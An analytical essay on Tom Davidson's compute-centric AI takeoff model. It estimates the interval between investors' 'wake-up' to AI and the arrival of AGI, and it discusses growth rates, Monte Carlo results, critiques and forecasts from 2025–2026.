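# The time between society's wake-up to AI and the arrival of AGI

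## What "wake-up" means in Davidson's model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI, whether one system or many working together, that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Plans for handling AGI usually assume that people with power and money will see it coming and act some time before it arrives. But if the world takes AI seriously only once AI is already very capable, few years may remain before AGI, and both lawmaking and safety research take years. The length of time between that recognition and AGI therefore matters separately from the date of AGI.

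The term "wake-up", as used here, comes from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a report that Tom Davidson wrote in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Davidson uses an economic simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Wake-up is one of the simulation's assumptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can try their own inputs.

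### How the model measures progress

Davidson builds on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train AGI, partly by analogy with brains, and when someone could afford that much. Davidson assumes that AGI could have been trained even with 2020 algorithms, given enough computation, possibly an enormous amount. His median guess is 10^36 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The largest training run at the time of writing had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

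Better algorithms enter as a discount on that bill. If the software of 2025 gets ten times as much out of each operation as the software of 2020 did, then one FLOP in 2025 is worth ten of the old ones. Davidson calls the discounted quantity effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Since the three factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives an example with made-up rates: spending grows at 30% a year, hardware efficiency at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%. Effective compute then rises a millionfold in about 13 years, because e^(1.1 × 12.6) is roughly a million. If spending stayed flat, the same increase would take about 17 years. Money also funds the research that improves chips and algorithms, so a change in how much people are willing to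 invest affects all three factors. Davidson calls such a change "wake-up".

The model also needs a scale for what AI can do, and Davidson uses the share of cognitive tasks within its reach. A cognitive task is any piece of work that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber this takes in looking at the leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do from one second to the next, but not the bodily labour. Each task counts in proportion to the money people earned by doing it in 2020:

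weight of a task = what everyone earned while doing it ÷ what everyone earned in total

World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so each 1% of tasks represents about $500 billion a year. Davidson admits that the share is hard to measure in practice, and that a list of tasks fixed in 2020 leaves out tasks created later.

AI can readily *perform* a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the work around it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI can readily *automate* the task if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion of similar quality each day.

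Wake-up in this sense doesn't require any firm to have deployed AI. AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks may have actually automated very few, and Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. But the simulation has no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it, which Davidson lists among its limitations.

### Who wakes up, and to what

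Davidson expects a wake-up because investment in AI was far smaller than the value he thinks AI could create. He believes that AI systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, and probably hundreds of trillions. When he wrote, the whole semiconductor industry took in about $550 billion a year, and the market for AI chips was perhaps $20 billion. He guessed that annual spending on people who write advanced AI software was between $10 billion and $100 billion. He puts the shortfall in investment at a factor of 100 to 10,000.

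Davidson grants that governments, chipmakers and investors already knew AI was strategically important, but he argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that their actions implied far too low an estimate of what it could do. Whether someone has woken up therefore depends on how they act. A head of government who gives speeches about the age of AI but funds AI like any other promising industry has not woken up in this sense.

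Davidson defines "wake-up" as the point when many key actors come to see that advanced AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year, which he expects to happen before anyone develops AGI. A footnote lists these actors as governments of powerful nations, leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. They will see it at the latest when AI actually produces that much value. Davidson thinks it will probably happen much earlier, as impressive demonstrations make it apparent that AI could take over much of cognitive labour. He then expects investment to grow as fast as it can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

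Governments are on that list, but the definition concerns their spending rather than a political awakening. The historical cases Davidson uses to guess how fast investment could grow include states buying and building, as in munitions output in the Second World War and American spending on defence and space research after it. The money might also come from AI companies that reinvest their earnings, or from outside investors persuaded by a demonstration. Davidson models neither source in detail and uses a rough overall growth rate instead.

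### The trigger

In Davidson's model, wake-up happens when the share of tasks that AI could readily automate passes a threshold. Davidson uses this share because a simulation can't directly calculate what ministers and executives understand. At each time step, the model finds the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into this share. At wake-up, which comes at the same moment for all actors, investment starts growing at faster rates.

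Davidson gives two different figures for the wake-up threshold. In the long summary on the Open Philanthropy site, he gives 6% of tasks as his current best guess, but in a footnote to the same document he gives 3%. The footnote also refers to AI that "has automated" 3% of tasks, which sounds like a stricter condition, though he explains elsewhere that he always means "readily" even when he omits the word. Later users of the interactive model, including a critic who went through its code, use 6%, so the 3% is probably left over from an earlier draft.

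The discrepancy matters little. With Davidson's best-guess settings, AI needs only about twice as much effective compute to reach 6% of tasks as to reach 3%, which is roughly a year of progress at the model's initial pace. Reaching 20%, where takeoff begins, takes closer to twenty times as much as reaching 6%.

Davidson's summary does not explain how he derived the 6% figure. At $500 billion for each percentage point, it corresponds to AI that could take over about $3 trillion of work a year. That is well short of the tens of trillions in the definition, which fits his view that the key actors will probably react to the prospect before the money arrives. The figure fits less well with his reason for starting takeoff at 20% rather than 5%, which is that a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%. If AI reached 6% mainly through driving, it might impress transport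 companies much more than defence ministries.

Davidson's weaker claim, that wake-up will have happened by the time AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, is better supported. If AI took over a fifth of the work and people moved to the other four fifths, each remaining task would have 25% more workers. On a naive calculation, world output would also rise by 25%, or about $20 trillion, which large investors would be unlikely to overlook. Still, Davidson says only that wake-up by this point is very likely.

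### From investors to society

In the model, wake-up has only economic effects. More money goes into chips, more people and equipment go into research, and a larger share of the world's computing power goes into training and running AI. The model has no variables for public concern or regulation, so it can't represent a wake-up that leads to a moratorium, even though that would be a wake-up in the everyday sense. When Davidson adjusts the simulation's results to reach his own overall probabilities, he allows for ordinary testing and step-by-step release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution.

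The clearest evidence that Davidson had investment in mind is that he treats political recognition separately. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists, as one of its measures of takeoff, the time from AI that convinces more than 30% of world leaders that AI will be transformative to AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson warns that his framework offers no straightforward way to predict such intervals, because someone would first have to decide which level of automation or rate of economic growth would convince that many leaders. He did not do so, and the 6% threshold can't be used in its place.

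Some of the later confusion comes from the wording of the original documents. Davidson's definition refers to key actors, but his list of limitations mentions "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after "the world" wakes up. On the model's website, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes "people" waking up to the economic potential of AI, though it immediately adds that they start to raise their investments. A reader who came across the term there could easily think it meant everybody.

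A 2025 update of Davidson's model uses newer figures for AI progress and calls the period between "societal wake-up" and full automation of the economy "crunch time". Societal wake-up comes when AI could automate a small but significant share of economic tasks. In the update's central scenario, this happens in 2026, and most of society wakes up to AGI that year. Investment in chips, energy and AI companies surges, as in Davidson's model. The update adds that public interest and concern intensify and regulators pay closer attention.

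The author acknowledges the change in a footnote, giving the model's threshold as 6% of economic tasks, alongside 20% of tasks in AI research and development. The author also concedes there that "societal wake-up" is a stylised reading of what Davidson mostly describes as a massive increase in investment, and that even the spending of early 2025 fell short of this. Companies had by then announced hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly for AI chips, whereas Davidson had in mind trillions spread over the whole supply chain. Near the end of the post, the author refers instead to the *industry's* wake-up, and starts crunch time at 20% automation of AI research and development.

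Davidson's model covers only what AI can do and how investors respond. Reading its wake-up date as the date when citizens and legislators catch on adds an assumption, that they respond to the same threshold at about the same time. This is not unreasonable, since an investment boom worth trillions of dollars would be hard to hide, and technology able to do 6% of the world's paid cognitive work would probably make news. But they might respond earlier, to a frightening incident or a popular product, or years later, once job losses are visible.

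## What wake-up changes in the model

In Davidson's model, investment grows at roughly its recent pace until AI reaches the 6% threshold. After that, investment in chip research, software research and chip production grows faster, as does the size of the largest training run.

The growth rates in the table are continuous, so a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g in a year. At 22% it grows by about 25% a year, and at 110% it roughly triples.

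| What grows | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Money and people in hardware research | about 4% | about 17% |
| People in software research | about 20% | about 25% |
| World spending on chips | 6% (semiconductor revenue, 2012–20) | about 22% |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | roughly 55% until 2030, then 0% | 72%, 75% or 110% |

Davidson gives three values for the last rate. In the body of the *Takeoff speeds report* he guesses that the share will grow tenfold every two years, which is about 110%, but he uses 75% when he adds up his estimates. His summary for Open Philanthropy gives 72% beside "~3X per year", although 72% would only double the share each year. He seems to have used the lower figures for his results. He says that effective compute in the largest run at first grows about fivefold a year, which matches the total of his rates if this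 one is 75%, whereas 110% would give more than sixfold. He also finds 55% and 450% conceivable, so the discrepancy is small compared with his uncertainty.

### Where the rates come from

Davidson describes his numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He assumes that supply limits investment after wake-up, because money can't immediately buy factories or experienced engineers. He points out that nobody could have bought $100 billion worth of AI chips in 2022. Nvidia, the largest seller, took in about $10 billion from data centres that year. He therefore looks for cases where an industry grew about as fast as it could.

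Davidson bases his estimate of growth in chip production on three main comparisons. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year. Revenue at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC grew 14% a year over the decade to 2021, and 29% a year over the last two years of that decade. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, it would grow 14% to 35% a year. He turns these figures into rough ranges of 20% to 30% for munitions, 15% to 30% for TSMC and 10% to 25% for factories, and averages the midpoints to get 22%. He would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

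The munitions comparison is the weakest of the three. Wartime governments could refit existing factories, which won't work for advanced chips, and chips have a much more complicated supply chain. Davidson also thinks it is optimistic to assume that the number of factories could double in the time it takes to build one.

He uses a growth rate of 17% a year for hardware research, which doubles the field about every four years. He looks mainly at the United States after the war, where defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962 and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, Nvidia and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, increased their research spending by 17% to 19% a year. He uses 25% for software research because the field is smaller and was already growing at 20% or more.

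More research spending doesn't raise progress by the same amount everywhere. From data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, Davidson estimates that each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research doubles the computation per dollar about 5.2 times:

growth in FLOP per dollar = 5.2 × growth in cumulative research spending

At 17% this gives 88% a year, which would double chips' value for money every nine months. But the formula uses cumulative spending, which has built up over decades, so a faster-growing annual budget takes a long time to speed up the total's growth. That growth passes 10% only about eight years after wake-up. Software efficiency responds sooner but less strongly, doubling about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research. Raising research growth from 20% to 25% therefore raises growth in software efficiency only from 25% to 31%.

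If AGI follows within a few years of wake-up, the faster growth of research budgets contributes little to the early acceleration, most of which comes from buying more chips and using a larger share of them in one training run. Davidson suspects he may be too cautious about research spending, which could more than double in a single jump, but he doubts that the field could use so much money well at once.

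### The ceilings

Davidson caps each kind of growth. Spending on chips can rise to 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year when he wrote. Spending on hardware research can rise to 3% of world output in the full report, or 1% in the summary. The difference hardly matters for the interval, because research spending growing at 17% a year would take about 15 years to reach even the lower cap. In his simulations, AGI also usually arrives before spending on chips reaches its cap.

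The cap that does matter limits the largest training run to about 10% of the world's computing capacity in a year, such as 30% of the world's computing power for four months. Once developers reach this cap, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, apart from improvements in software.

### The feedback loop

A larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks. Some of these tasks are part of AI research, so chips and algorithms improve faster. Others add to world output. The model sets spending on chips as a share of output, so this spending rises as output grows. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, for example, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Better algorithms, better chips and more money then allow an even larger training run.

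Money drives most of the acceleration at first. In a simple version of the model, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it has automated multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does 6% of the tasks, AI adds 6 percentage points. The growing number of human researchers adds about 25. AI's contribution overtakes theirs when AI does about a quarter of the tasks.

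The crossover for hardware research also comes at about a quarter. Part of that work needs laboratory equipment, which AI can't replace, but the human contribution also grows more slowly. The crossover for spending on chips comes at about 45%, because Davidson attributes half of world output to physical capital. He expects all the real figures to be somewhat higher, since the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest.

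With the threshold at 6%, AI progress speeds up for a while after wake-up mainly because people spend more. If they woke up only when AI could do a quarter of the work, the surge in spending would add to an acceleration that AI was already causing.

### Unused room to scale up

A late wake-up can also leave less time because developers still have room to increase their spending on training. Davidson estimates that the world's chips in 2022 could perform between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. A tenth of that is 1,000 to 10,000 times what the largest training run used, which left three to four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of unused room. Someone with enough money could in principle have trained a vastly larger model without anyone making more chips, although the engineering would have been very hard.

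Davidson expects the room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because he projects that spending on the largest run will grow about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's stock of suitable chips grows only about fivefold. The 55% in the table comes from this projection. He warns that his estimate of the world's computing capacity could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

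Suppose that AGI takes 100 times as much effective compute as the AI that triggers wake-up, and ignore automation. After wake-up, chip production, chip quality and software together grow at about 76% a year in Davidson's early estimates, so the hundredfold increase would take six years. If developers can also raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips tenfold, at 75% a year, it would take only three.

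Davidson describes a more extreme case, in which one large actor buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model 100 times larger than any before it. If AGI isn't much harder to build than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, that purchase alone could close most of the gap between the two.

This danger comes from spending being low relative to what AI can do. A late wake-up leaves less room for a sudden jump if training budgets have already risen for years.

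Scaling up early could prevent the jump by leaving little or no room to scale up further when AI becomes very capable. Davidson notes this but doesn't recommend it. He warns that larger training runs might themselves cause wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety work and other preparation.

In the same example, if developers had already raised the share tenfold, AI would have reached the wake-up threshold about three years sooner. AGI would still have arrived on the same date, so the interval would have been about three years longer. When the calculation also includes automation and the extra investment that follows wake-up, AGI arrives earlier too. Early scaling could therefore leave more time between wake-up and AGI but less time overall before AGI arrives.

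### One switch or a gradual rise

In the model, every actor starts investing faster at the same moment, and none weighs the cost of a training run against its potential profit. When a reader asked about profit incentives, Davidson conceded that leaving them out was a significant weakness.

As Davidson acknowledged, this could make takeoff look too fast. AI companies might create enormous value but capture little of it, for instance because competition drives down their prices. They might then be unable to raise money for training runs that cost much more than $5 billion, even after many people had woken up to AI.

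Epoch AI has since built a model in which investment responds to expected returns. In *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides the world's resources between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. Building up capital quickly costs extra, so investment doesn't jump straight to its ideal level. The basic version has no wake-up because the planner foresees from the start what AI will be worth.

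One optional addition makes the planner uncertain how much computing power is needed to automate work. The planner invests more cautiously at first and revises its beliefs as results come in. This is closer to how investors might wake up, because each new result can change their plans a little. Another option makes the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research and so spend too little on it.

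However, in *GATE*, a planner who cares about everyone's consumption decides how much to invest, whereas companies invest to make a profit. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. The model gives a reason for investment to rise, but it doesn't settle Davidson's worry about whether AI companies can capture enough of the value they create.

*GATE* also has a weakness in the later part of the interval. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, objects that the model's assumptions in effect ignore AI that works faster or better than people. He does think it handles the step from AI revenue to new chip factories better than Davidson's model does. If his objection is right, *GATE* is more useful for the years when money drives progress than for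 the years when AI does most of the research.

### Have investors already woken up?

Davidson gives the example that nobody could have bought $100 billion worth of AI chips in early 2022. By early 2025, companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. This was still well below the trillions a year he describes, especially since announced plans can cover several years.

In the model, however, spending reaches trillions of dollars well after wake-up, so lower spending doesn't show that investors have yet to wake up. If the whole semiconductor industry grew from $550 billion a year at Davidson's 22% rate, it would take almost six years to reach $2 trillion, and AGI might come before then.

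Fast growth in training budgets doesn't settle the question either, because budgets were already growing faster than Davidson expects them to grow later. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put growth in spending on the largest training runs at about threefold (half an OOM) a year over the past decade. Between 20% and full automation, he expects spending to only about double each year, as developers run into limits on their budgets and on the number of chips in the world.

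A better test is whether investment is limited mainly by willingness to pay, as it is before wake-up, or by the supply of chips and skilled people, as it is afterwards. The announcements of early 2025 suggest that a few large technology companies were becoming limited mainly by supply. They are much weaker evidence about governments and armed forces, which Davidson also counts among the key actors. In early 2025, the world was probably between the model's two states.

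If investment rises gradually, the interval no longer has a clear starting point. Someone who counts from the first hundreds of billions of dollars will get a longer interval than someone who waits for trillions, even if they agree on when AGI will arrive. A gradual rise also uses up some of the room to scale before AI becomes very capable, which makes a sudden jump less likely. But the higher spending speeds up AI progress, so some of the time before AGI may already have passed when people agree that wake-up has happened.

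## How many years the model puts between wake-up and AGI

Davidson's main estimate is that takeoff will probably last about three years. The time from wake-up to AGI is longer, because wake-up comes at 6% automation and takeoff doesn't start until 20%.

Some writers use "takeoff" for a different period, the one from AGI to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks). Davidson expects this to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow down. AI software already doubles in efficiency about once a year, and he expects AGI to increase the labour that goes into improving it more than tenfold. The first doubling after AGI might then take a month. Slow experiments and long training runs could delay progress, but he still thinks a year would be enough.

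### The published estimates

In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson starts with a world in which people build AI but use it only for demonstrations. He assumes that AGI needs 10,000 times (4 OOMs) more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of tasks, a difference he calls the effective FLOP gap. If the largest training run grows by half an OOM a year on average, takeoff lasts 8 years. Adding the full simulation's other bottlenecks raises this to 12 years, and then including the work that AI itself does cuts it to 5.

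Those results use Davidson's best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI also ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, each with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff fell to 2.9 years. One reason is that they excluded combinations in which AGI needs little computation but the gap is large, since AI would then already be automating much of the economy. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. Another reason is that in many runs AI research is easier to automate than other work, which speeds up everything else.

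| Interval, in years | AGI training requirement (median) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of economic tasks | 10^36 FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20% to 100% of economic tasks | 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10^36 FLOP | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10^31 FLOP | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

The table has no row for the time from wake-up to AGI because Davidson doesn't report it. On the model's website, the median date from the same simulations is mid-2036 for wake-up, early 2038 for 20% automation and early 2043 for full automation. The 6.7 years between the first and last of these dates isn't a reliable estimate of the median time from wake-up to AGI, because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events. For takeoff, which runs from 20% to full automation,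 the median dates are 5 years apart, but the median length is 2.9 years.

Subtracting the median wake-up date from the median AGI date doesn't reliably give the median interval, because the run in the middle for one date is usually not in the middle for the other. Even when the same run is in the middle for both, its interval may not be the median. If wake-up comes in 2027, 2036 and 2050 in three hypothetical runs, and AGI follows in 2029, 2043 and 2053, the median dates are seven years apart. But the intervals are two, seven and three years, so the median interval is three. The website's median dates also include the 11% of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100, whereas the takeoff figures leave them out.

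The average dates for wake-up and full automation are 6.9 years apart. If both averages cover the same runs, this is also the average gap between the two events, though a few very slow runs raise it.

The rows for AI research are a better guide to a typical run. Across the simulations, the dates at which AI could automate 20% of AI research are almost the same as the wake-up dates. The medians are about a month apart, and the 10th percentiles about two months. The median time from 20% to full automation of AI research is 4.3 years. The 20% date and the wake-up date may differ in any given run, but the model's typical interval between wake-up and AGI is probably a little over four years, though it could easily be two years or ten.

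### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from the simulation. Suppose AGI needs 5 OOMs more effective compute than the AI that triggers wake-up. This is close to Davidson's settings, which use 4 OOMs for takeoff and a little over 1 for the climb from 6% to 20%.

Developers cover 1 OOM by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. They can do this while chips and algorithms improve, so it adds no time. The other 4 OOMs come from better algorithms, better chips and more chips, at 0.4 OOMs a year:

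4 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 10 years

Automation shortens the ten years. In Davidson's simple approximation, the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. When AI does half the tasks, progress is twice as fast, and when it does three quarters, four times as fast. If people still do a share f of the tasks at the start, the remaining progress to AGI takes f/2 times as long as it would without automation. At wake-up f is 0.94, so the ten years shrink to 4.7, or about 5.

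If the gap is 3 OOMs instead, the larger share of chips still covers 1 of them, and the other 2 take 5 years without automation or about 2.5 years with it. Making the gap 40% smaller therefore halves the interval.

Most of the interval passes before progress becomes very fast. In the 5-OOM example, AI reaches half of all tasks after about 3.4 of the 4.7 years. The Monte Carlo results show a similar pattern. The median doubling time for software efficiency falls from 2.4 years at five years before full automation to about ten weeks at one year before. Someone who judged the remaining time by the pace just after wake-up would expect AGI to arrive much later than it does.

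### The 2025 recalculation

The 2025 update of the model changes two inputs. Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, in line with newer data from Epoch AI, and the training requirement for AGI falls from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The author based the new requirement on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024, which had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. On the model's curve, full automation requires about 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than those systems used.

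With Davidson's best-guess settings, the website's model put full automation in 2040. Faster growth alone moved this to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together they moved it to late 2028. The author's own scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

Crunch time shrinks much less, from 4 years to 2 or 3. The lower requirement brings wake-up and AGI forward together, because the author keeps the gap between them about the same. Faster growth matters more before wake-up than after it, since Davidson already assumed that growth would speed up at wake-up.

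The update's two starting points for crunch time, societal wake-up and 20% automation of AI research, happen at nearly the same time in Davidson's model, so the estimate of 2 or 3 years roughly applies to both. They would happen further apart if AI research turned out to be much easier or harder to automate than Davidson assumes.

The update also forecast that by the end of 2025, AI would be able to automate roughly 10% of AI research and Anthropic would probably reach AI Safety Level 3, a tier in its own safety policy for more dangerous models. Anthropic applied Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had established that its model required them. The update forecast that AI would be able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, but that this would speed up AI progress very little until 2028.

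The speed-up seems to have come sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On Davidson's formula, AI that does 20% of research tasks raises research output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, so the forecast for 2026 looks about right or slightly low.

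This is strong evidence about one company, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says in a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Is the gap the right size?

The interval depends heavily on the effective FLOP gap, and Davidson's evidence for its size is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about 5 OOMs. A comparison with brains gives a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger would add 120 points if the trend held that far, which is a very big assumption. Davidson thinks this would be enough to cross the gap, and a model ten times larger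 needs about 100 times more training compute, or 2 OOMs. But the gap could exceed 5 OOMs if AI must train on tasks that last months rather than seconds. He settles on 4 OOMs and considers anything from 1 to 8 possible.

A reviewer of Davidson's report objects to this reasoning in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest paid work for AI. Differences in ability at a single task don't measure this, because AI has far surpassed people at some tasks while barely starting on others. The reviewer thinks that brain comparisons give only a minimum, and that Davidson should take the largest of his minimums instead of averaging them with everything else.

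This is a good objection, and it makes the interval longer. In the worked example, each additional order of magnitude adds a little over a year. Davidson has one argument for a smaller gap. If companies must reorganise whole jobs before AI can do any part of them, AI good enough to take over 20% of tasks may be nearly good enough to take over the rest.

A critic who went through the model's code found a related problem. The code uses the size of the gap to estimate how hard the easy tasks are. If someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps his figure for 20%, the compute needed for 6% falls by a factor of about ten. Wake-up then comes roughly 2.5 years earlier, although nobody has learned anything about easy tasks. If they instead expect a clever algorithm to turn 20%-capable AI into AGI almost at once, wake-up comes 3 years later.

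The model therefore exaggerates how much the interval depends on the gap. Davidson replies that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, tasks below 20% probably are too. That is reasonable without other information, but it doesn't help someone who has evidence only about the hardest tasks. Davidson also expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but his best-guess settings make it about half as large. Correcting this would probably put wake-up further ahead of AGI.

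### Delays, jumps and missing tests

The model leaves out the time organisations take to adopt AI, and including it lengthens the interval. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, where no customers need persuading. He adds about 30% to the length of takeoff for delays and for other work the model omits, such as gathering data. The reviewer thinks delays could also change the shape of takeoff, because progress can't keep accelerating without limit if each improvement takes a minimum time to put into use.

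Sudden algorithmic advances would shorten the interval. When Davidson wrote, the reviewer thought some new way of prompting or combining language models might produce AGI within a few years. The reviewer also argues that a better algorithm can be worth more at larger scale, but the model gives it the same value at every scale. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, gained more from additional compute than the design they replaced. The reviewer calculates that one such advance would be worth about 150 times more at 10^36 FLOP than at 10^24.

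Davidson estimates about a 6% chance of a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Mostly because such jumps are possible, he adds about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. His final estimate has the same 3-year median as the simulation but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

The reviewer also complains that nobody had tested the model against the past, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next decade. A failed test could move the interval either way. Some of the model's forecasts can now be checked. In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo ran the model with a much lower training requirement, 3 × 10^29 FLOP. In that run, AI automated 4% of AI research tasks in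 2024 and 32% in 2026. Those figures are close to the ones in the 2025 update and fit METR's findings at Anthropic fairly well, though nobody has measured the share directly. This match is evidence for a training requirement far below Davidson's median, which in his simulations also means a shorter takeoff.

### Five arguments for later AGI

Trent Kannegieter argues in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* that Davidson's dates for AGI are too early. An obstacle that delays AGI lengthens the time between wake-up and AGI only if it delays wake-up by less.

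Kannegieter expects training data to get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and copyright lawsuits put other text off limits. He also argues that language models lack common sense, and that more compute won't fix this. Both problems would lengthen the interval if they mainly held AI back on the hardest tasks. Davidson replied that data made by AI might end up better than ordinary internet text, and that abstract reasoning might come with scale. AI's advances in mathematics since then have made the argument about reasoning much weaker.

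Kannegieter also thinks AI will raise economic output less than Davidson assumes, leaving less money for chips and research. Davidson agreed that his assumptions about growth were unrealistic, but thought the share of output that people invest matters far more than total output. He expected a large effect only if slow growth delayed wake-up.

The argument that is easiest to quantify is that research teams duplicate each other's work, so doubling the number of researchers yields much less than double the progress. With a stronger penalty for duplication, the model puts full automation in 2045 instead of 2040. A commenter using other settings got a delay of only two or three years. Davidson pointed out that the penalty could make AI *more* useful near AGI, because a developer could run fewer copies at higher speed instead of many side by side. The penalty may therefore slow progress in the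 years after wake-up but make the final acceleration sharper.

Kannegieter also argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would set AI back by about 20 months. An invasion after wake-up would lengthen the interval, while an earlier one would mostly delay both wake-up and AGI.

### Evidence and forecasts from late 2026

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updates the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds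 that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

METR's data show how fast time horizons are growing more reliably than how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that error shifts the date of any milestone by only about five months.

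It is less clear how much this progress carries over to work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The measures that show acceleration in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also come mostly from programming and mathematics. AGI has to do all cognitive work, so if judgement improves slowly, the last part of the interval could be long even when AI writes nearly all the code.

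Davidson now expects AGI sooner. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that AI is better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is less sure that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Research at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks he had seen from economists. He thinks a shortage could still come later.

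In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

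The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts concern slightly different endpoints, but they show roughly how much informed people disagree. If wake-up happened in 2026, the gap would be at most about four years on Patel's view, close to the model's typical interval, and about fourteen years on Erdil's median forecast, near the slow end of the model's range.

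## Whether recognition comes in time for governance and safety work

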